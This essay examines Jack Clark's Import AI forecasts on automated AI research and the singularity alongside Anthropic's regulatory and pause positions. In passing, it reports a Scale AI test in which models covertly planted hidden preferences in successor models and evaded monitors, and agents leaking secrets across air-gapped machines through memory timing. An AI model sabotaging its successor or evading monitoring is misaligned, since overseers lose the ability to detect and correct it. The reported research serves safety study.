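A test that summer seemed to prove Bradley right. In *Import AI 467*, Clark described how researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the people who had written those papers to review its work. The reviewers rejected both attempts. The agent had done the engineering but settled on a few ideas too early and couldn't abandon the bad ones. Clark commented that "the singularity could be delayed". In the same issue, he reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and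 computer science. He wasn't sure whether to call that creativity, since people had chosen the problems.

By October he had moved the other way. *Import AI 476* covers TasteVal, a benchmark that tests how well a model designs experiments and learns from them across eight AI research tasks. Model scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat a baseline drawn from 24 human experts by a factor of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead may be small. Clark wrote that he now thought full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one, was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, but he gave no new percentage.

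TasteVal is evidence against only part of Bradley's objection. It gave each model a fixed problem, so it did not test whether the model could find a problem worth solving.

Clark also moved rather quickly from automated AI research to recursive self-improvement. An AI that builds its successor by today's methods would save a great deal of labour, but each new model would still need months of computing time, and the method wouldn't get better just because a machine was running it. Human researchers have good ideas all the time without setting off explosive progress. For progress to speed up dramatically, AI systems would have to get more out of the same computers than people do, and keep widening that lead. TasteVal hints at this, but only on small tasks.

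### How small errors could add up

Clark's May essay also includes a short calculation about misalignment. Suppose that a technique for aligning an AI system is 99.9 percent accurate, and that each system uses it to build the next. After *n* generations the accuracy is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times:

- after 50 generations, 0.999^50 ≈ 0.951, or about 95 percent
- after 500 generations, 0.999^500 ≈ 0.606, or about 61 percent

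A fault too small to notice in one generation therefore becomes large after many. This calculation holds only if the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. If checks caught nine errors in ten, the loss per generation would fall to 0.01 percent, and about 95 percent would remain after 500 generations. Reaching 500 generations would also take more than 40 years at one a month.

The example could also be too hopeful, because a slightly misaligned system might align its successor less well or hide the fault from the people checking. Errors would then grow faster than the formula allows. Clark didn't say what "99.9 percent accurate" would mean for something like honesty, and nobody knows how to measure it that precisely. So the numbers are only an illustration of why occasional checks by people would matter so much.

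### The singularity speech

Later in May, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, published a lecture he had given at Oxford on dealing with AI's success, alongside a story that tried to imagine a good singularity. By October he no longer treated the singularity as fiction. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, he told economists and bankers, "The singularity is here." Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, published the text two days later.

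He based this on AI's results in science. Researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch and to propose solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The top score on FrontierMath was now 94 percent, up from the 25 percent by o3 that had so impressed him. He wrote most about TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems that physicists had compiled. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high eighties, but it kept rejecting some of the official answers as wrong. The physicists checked and found subtle errors in their own calculations, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

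Clark argued that frontier science demands creativity, so systems that succeed at it will probably succeed at AI research too, and that this would have explosive effects on innovation. He was no longer pessimistic about economic growth. Anthropic had modelled an economy in which AI can do a broad range of tasks and spreads quickly, and in that scenario US output reaches $44 trillion by 2030.

Whether he was right depends a good deal on the definition. Clark quoted the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described progress driven by intelligence greater than human. Clark's own standard is lower, requiring only that science and technology move too fast for people to keep up. Mathematics comes closest to meeting that standard. In *Import AI 480*, Clark reported that a system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved a conjecture about quantum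 computers that had been open since 2008. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and a proof-checking program accepted every step.

Laboratory science is further behind. On SciUniverse, a test of 92 tasks in a partly automated laboratory, the best model passed 45.3 percent. Clark told the IMF that having many new drugs is of little use if doctors can test only a handful. Even if a model scores well on exams, science as a whole speeds up only when people can build and test the results. The singularity in Clark's sense seems to have begun in mathematics and software, but it's too early to say the same of medicine.

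The speech was mostly about benefits, but Clark mentioned biological and cyber weapons and warned that people could lose control of AI if companies let it do AI research with too little oversight. In his introduction he promised to say more about the risks in coming issues. Over the next five, he did so in comments on other people's research rather than in a long essay. In one issue, he described agents that OpenAI had asked to pass secrets between machines with no network connection. The agents succeeded by timing how fast the processor's memory responded. Clark compared containing such systems to stopping leaks in a pipe while the water pressure rises.

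The most relevant item, in *Import AI 481*, describes a test in which Scale AI had models help train a successor while secretly pursuing a side task, such as planting a hidden preference in it. The models achieved the side task in 180 of 374 runs. Monitoring systems set to raise few false alarms caught between 56 and 81 percent of those successes. The result shows that current monitors would miss too many faults to stop errors from building up over generations. It doesn't show whether a model would choose to do this, because the researchers had told the models to.

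None of this changed the date in Clark's March 2025 forecast. Powerful AI is defined by a list of abilities, and the forecast period, late 2026 to early 2027, has only just begun. The physics results fit the first ability on the list well. The evidence for the others is more mixed. On Realtime-Bench, a test of games and web tasks in which delays matter, the best model succeeded only 36 percent of the time.

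Automated AI research hasn't arrived either, but it is closer than it was in May. Clark told the IMF that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the research AI could do alone. At Mirendil, a start-up that wants to automate AI research, one researcher working with AI tools trained a respectable coding model in three and a half months for less than $10 million in computing. Clark thought that a year earlier the job would have taken a team of ten or more. Mirendil said it had not reached fully autonomous self-improvement, but was closer than ever.

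## How did the newsletter relate to Anthropic's public positions?

Import AI is Clark's own publication, but he also helped decide what Anthropic told governments. Where he and the company agree, it is therefore often impossible to tell who persuaded whom, and the dates show only who published first. Clark was Anthropic's head of policy until March 2026, when he became head of public benefit and the company launched the Anthropic Institute, an in-house group that studies AI's effects on society. Press reports differ on who runs the institute. The podcast Wisdom of Crowds introduced Clark as its head, while Quartz (2026) named Marina Favaro, who wrote an essay with him that June.

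### Clark's stake and how he discloses it

Clark has a large financial stake in Anthropic. Forbes put his fortune at $15.5 billion in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), and most of it is presumably Anthropic stock. When he told the IMF a month later that the singularity had begun, the company was preparing to list its shares, and talk of a scientific revolution could help to sell them. The expected valuation had just slipped from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, according to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026).

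Clark believed in AI before he became wealthy, though. The day after the first issue of Import AI, he told Joe Weisenthal, a colleague at Bloomberg, that he had left because AI was more important than anything else, 字母榜 reported.

Clark is open about his position at Anthropic. His biography on the newsletter's page names the company, and in his 2025 speech he said he felt responsible for the role of "my company". In his introduction to issue 477, he called himself a "narrator" of AI, a "principle agent" behind it and a "translator" between communities, and added that he was trying to be clear about his "own culpability".

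He seldom repeats the disclosure where it would help most. He mentioned Anthropic's models in every issue from 478 to 482 without noting that he co-founded the company that sells them. In one of these items he put three exclamation marks after a score by Claude Opus 5.5. He also reviews competitors, and in issue 476 he called new models from Reflection and Mistral "worse-than-Chinese" in his headlines. The scores he printed mostly support this, but on one coding test Mistral's model scored 62, beating one of the Chinese models (61) and trailing another (68).

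Clark also reports bad results for Claude. He covered the test in which reviewers rejected both of a Claude agent's research papers. His write-up of Scale AI's sabotage experiment included the finding that Claude Opus 5 was one of the two models most capable of sabotage. So he doesn't seem to slant individual results, though readers can't know which papers he left out.

The newsletter also led Simon Willison to take Clark's predictions seriously. Ten years of summaries are a fair reason to trust Clark's reading of a paper, but a weaker one to trust his judgment of Anthropic.

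### Regulation in 2024

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, nine months before Clark's essay on GPT-2. The policy ties safeguards to how dangerous the abilities of the company's models are. If a model crossed a threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter protections. It also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

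Anthropic's policy was compatible with most of what Clark wrote in June 2024. It depended on what a model could do, not on a forecast of when it would be able to do it, and it gave governments no new power. But Anthropic also hoped that such policies would shape future laws, and Clark's warning that governments rarely give power back applies to those laws.

The first big test was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and let the state sue them. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed new state agency and to stop the state from punishing companies before any harm had happened. Clark had already listed new regulatory bodies among his objections in the newsletter the month before. Legislators then changed the bill a good deal. In August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably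 outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it in September.

Anthropic was therefore more willing to accept an enforceable law than Clark's essay suggests. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because the amended bill no longer created the agency.

Anthropic later ran into a problem that Clark had partly foreseen when he argued that experts are bad at predicting harm. In a post on the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it often couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous even after building it. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available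 before they end.

### Transparency and the dispute with Sacks

In his October 2025 speech, Clark told the public to "force us" to share data. Anthropic had already been asking for transparency rules for months. These rules require AI companies to publish information about their systems, tests and effects, but don't require them to get permission to build anything. Anthropic proposed a federal version in July 2025. In September it endorsed SB 53, a California bill requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and Governor Newsom signed it that month.

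The newsletter followed the company on this, but Clark asked for more. He told people who worry about jobs to demand economic data, and those who worry about mental health or child safety to demand that companies monitor for harm and report it. A law about catastrophic risk covers little of what he told them to demand. He also thought that people in AI should spend less time promoting their own theories of disaster and more time listening to labor groups, social groups and religious leaders. He said the public would "surely want—and deserves" a vote.

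Anthropic could have published such data without being forced to. One reason to require it by law is that the law would bind Anthropic's competitors too. Another is that companies left to themselves will choose the measurements that suit them.

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, attacked the speech the day after Clark published it. He accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules written in its own favor, and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack perplexing. A week later, Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

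Sacks was partly right. Clark said in the speech that a crisis gives politicians "air cover for more ambitious things" and that some crisis would surely come, which a suspicious reader could take for a plan. Anthropic has also written that encouraging rules like SB 53 was what its own policy had "set out to do", and a law modeled on what a company already does will cost that company less than it costs others.

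Still, making large companies publish documents is a poor way to keep small ones out. A licensing system would work much better, and Clark had publicly opposed licensing in 2024. He had made some of Sacks's arguments himself, including that rules can discourage people from building things and that some advocates of strict rules sound unreasonable.

### Two ways to talk about danger

Clark built his speech around a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find real creatures. He described staring at the newest system in the dark, "sure it is coming to life".

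Three months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asked people to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both believing that disaster is inevitable and thinking about the risks in a quasi-religious way. He complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent, using language that recalled religion or science fiction. He said they had called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and he thought this had made a backlash inevitable. He was writing about an earlier period and didn't mention Clark, but Clark's image of a creature coming to life in the dark is pretty close to the language Amodei criticized.

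The policy advice in Amodei's essay resembles what Clark had published 19 months earlier, in 2024. Amodei warned that regulations often backfire, wanted them to be as simple as possible, and supported limited rules while people find out whether they need stronger ones.

Amodei and Clark don't seem to disagree much about the danger. Amodei wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023. Clark said in his speech that he would call Amodei early in the morning or late at night, worried that Amodei kept being right, and that Amodei would answer that there was very little time. They differ over how to tell the public. Amodei worries that frightening language will turn people against the cause, while Clark thinks people may stop paying attention to the danger if they are soothed. Sacks's reaction is some evidence that Amodei's worry is justified.

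### What Clark knew when he made his forecast

In May 2026 Clark wrote that public information had led him, reluctantly, to expect automated AI research by the end of 2028. Some readers asked why he presented this as a discovery when his company already believed something similar. The timing gave them reason to ask, because Clark published the forecast on a Monday and that Thursday the Anthropic Institute released a research agenda in which it reported signs that AI was speeding up AI research. The institute had first shared the agenda with Axios, which covered both the forecast and the agenda in *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

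A month later, Clark and Favaro published internal evidence in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*:

- Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026.
- In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Anthropic's best model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI.
- On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate had reached 76 percent, up 50 points in six months.

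Clark must have known some of this when he wrote issue 455. It would have been better to say so, because readers could then have judged how much his forecast depended on information they couldn't see. But he had a good reason to argue from public tests, which outsiders can check. Readers have to take Anthropic's own numbers on trust, and another Claude model judged which coding sessions had succeeded.

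The company's essay was also more careful than the newsletter in some ways. Clark and Favaro warned that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. They reported that Anthropic's best model suggested a better next step 64 percent of the time in an experiment on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A footnote added that the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well. This suggests that Claude is good at catching mistakes but is not yet a better guide than a researcher who is working well.

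The essay also gives no date or percentage for recursive self-improvement, so the 60 percent forecast is Clark's alone. Anthropic did repeat his main argument, that most AI research is incremental, a month after it appeared in the newsletter.

### Slowing down

In 2024, Clark opposed a worldwide halt to AI development. By the summer of 2026, he and Anthropic both wanted the world to be able to arrange one, though in the meantime the company had dropped its promise to stop on its own.

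Anthropic dropped the promise in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its post, Anthropic blamed the ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the highest safety standards alone. It cited a RAND report that described fully protecting a model against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

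The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances, but this requirement didn't yet apply to the company's models at the time.

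The change is also relevant to Clark's claim that policy is a ratchet. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, and Anthropic withdrew this one after less than two and a half years. Anyone who fears that governments never give up power also has reason to worry about promises that nobody can enforce.

In their June essay, Clark and Favaro set out the company's new position. They thought it would be good to have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, and they expected Anthropic to do so if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. They wrote that a pause by one company would be easy to arrange but "accomplishes much less", because it would only change who is in front. Nolan (2026) covered the essay for Fortune in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, but the headline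 claimed that Anthropic "urges a global pause", which is more than they asked for.

Clark and Favaro acknowledged that verification would be hard. A country can hide a training run much more easily than a missile silo, and the computers involved have many other uses. Whoever cheats could take the lead. An agreement would also have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Arms treaties show that such agreements are possible, but Clark and Favaro noted that the trust and inspection systems behind those treaties took decades to build.

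Clark said on the BBC that AI has a gas pedal but no brake pedal (Islam and Hays, *We need to stop AI developing without humans, says Anthropic co-founder*). He also compared AI with the oil boom of the 20th century (The News International, *Anthropic’s Jack Clark calls for ability to slow down AI progression*, 2026). He had made a similar comparison in Import AI in 2023.

That summer about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Amodei signed it. In issue 467, Clark called slowing down "a giant collective action problem", because everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed down, but each one loses ground if it does so alone. He added that some levels of intelligence might, for now, be too dangerous to reach.

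He used the phrase again in an NPR interview on 15 September (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*). It was an awkward week for Anthropic because Jacob Coxon, a researcher there for three years, had just resigned in alarm (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

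The newsletter mostly followed Anthropic on slowing down AI development, but Clark went a little further in his October speech to the IMF. He said the world would need to go "slowly and deliberately", "to pace or otherwise control" AI's development, and to make serious rules for the companies building it. He said people would have to work together, but he didn't repeat Anthropic's condition that the others must slow down too.

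In the same speech he urged governments to build data centers, laboratories and robots, and regretted that few had listened to similar advice from him over the past ten years. The two requests are compatible, since a country could use existing AI widely while developers took longer over the next model. But the same data centers can also train new models, and more data centers would be good for Anthropic's business.

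Some critics thought even the June essay was too alarmed. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputed the premise that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Clark and Favaro had partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that progress might stall, though they thought this unlikely, and that even a system that improved itself would have to wait for clinical trials, elections and factories. Ojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, observed that people read the essay according to what they already thought of Anthropic, with believers seeing an honest warning from inside and skeptics seeing "safety theater".

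### Building what it warns about

Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in alarm, wrote that AI models would soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything", PBS reported. Fortune headlined its story about his resignation with the words "Gambling with our lives".

Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while working toward it. In the June essay, Anthropic reported that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It also said that if it stopped alone, the least cautious developers might catch up, which could leave everyone less safe.

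But that answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own account of its first policy. In February the company wrote that the old policy had pushed it to build stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. If one company's promises could lead others to strengthen theirs, withdrawing the most demanding promises could also lead others to weaken theirs. Anthropic already had strong rivals in 2023, when it promised to pause. The differences since then were that the law it hoped for hadn't come and the thresholds were much closer.

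Clark has accepted some personal responsibility. He told the IMF that AI research done by AI would probably need rules, but he didn't say what Anthropic should do if those rules come too late.
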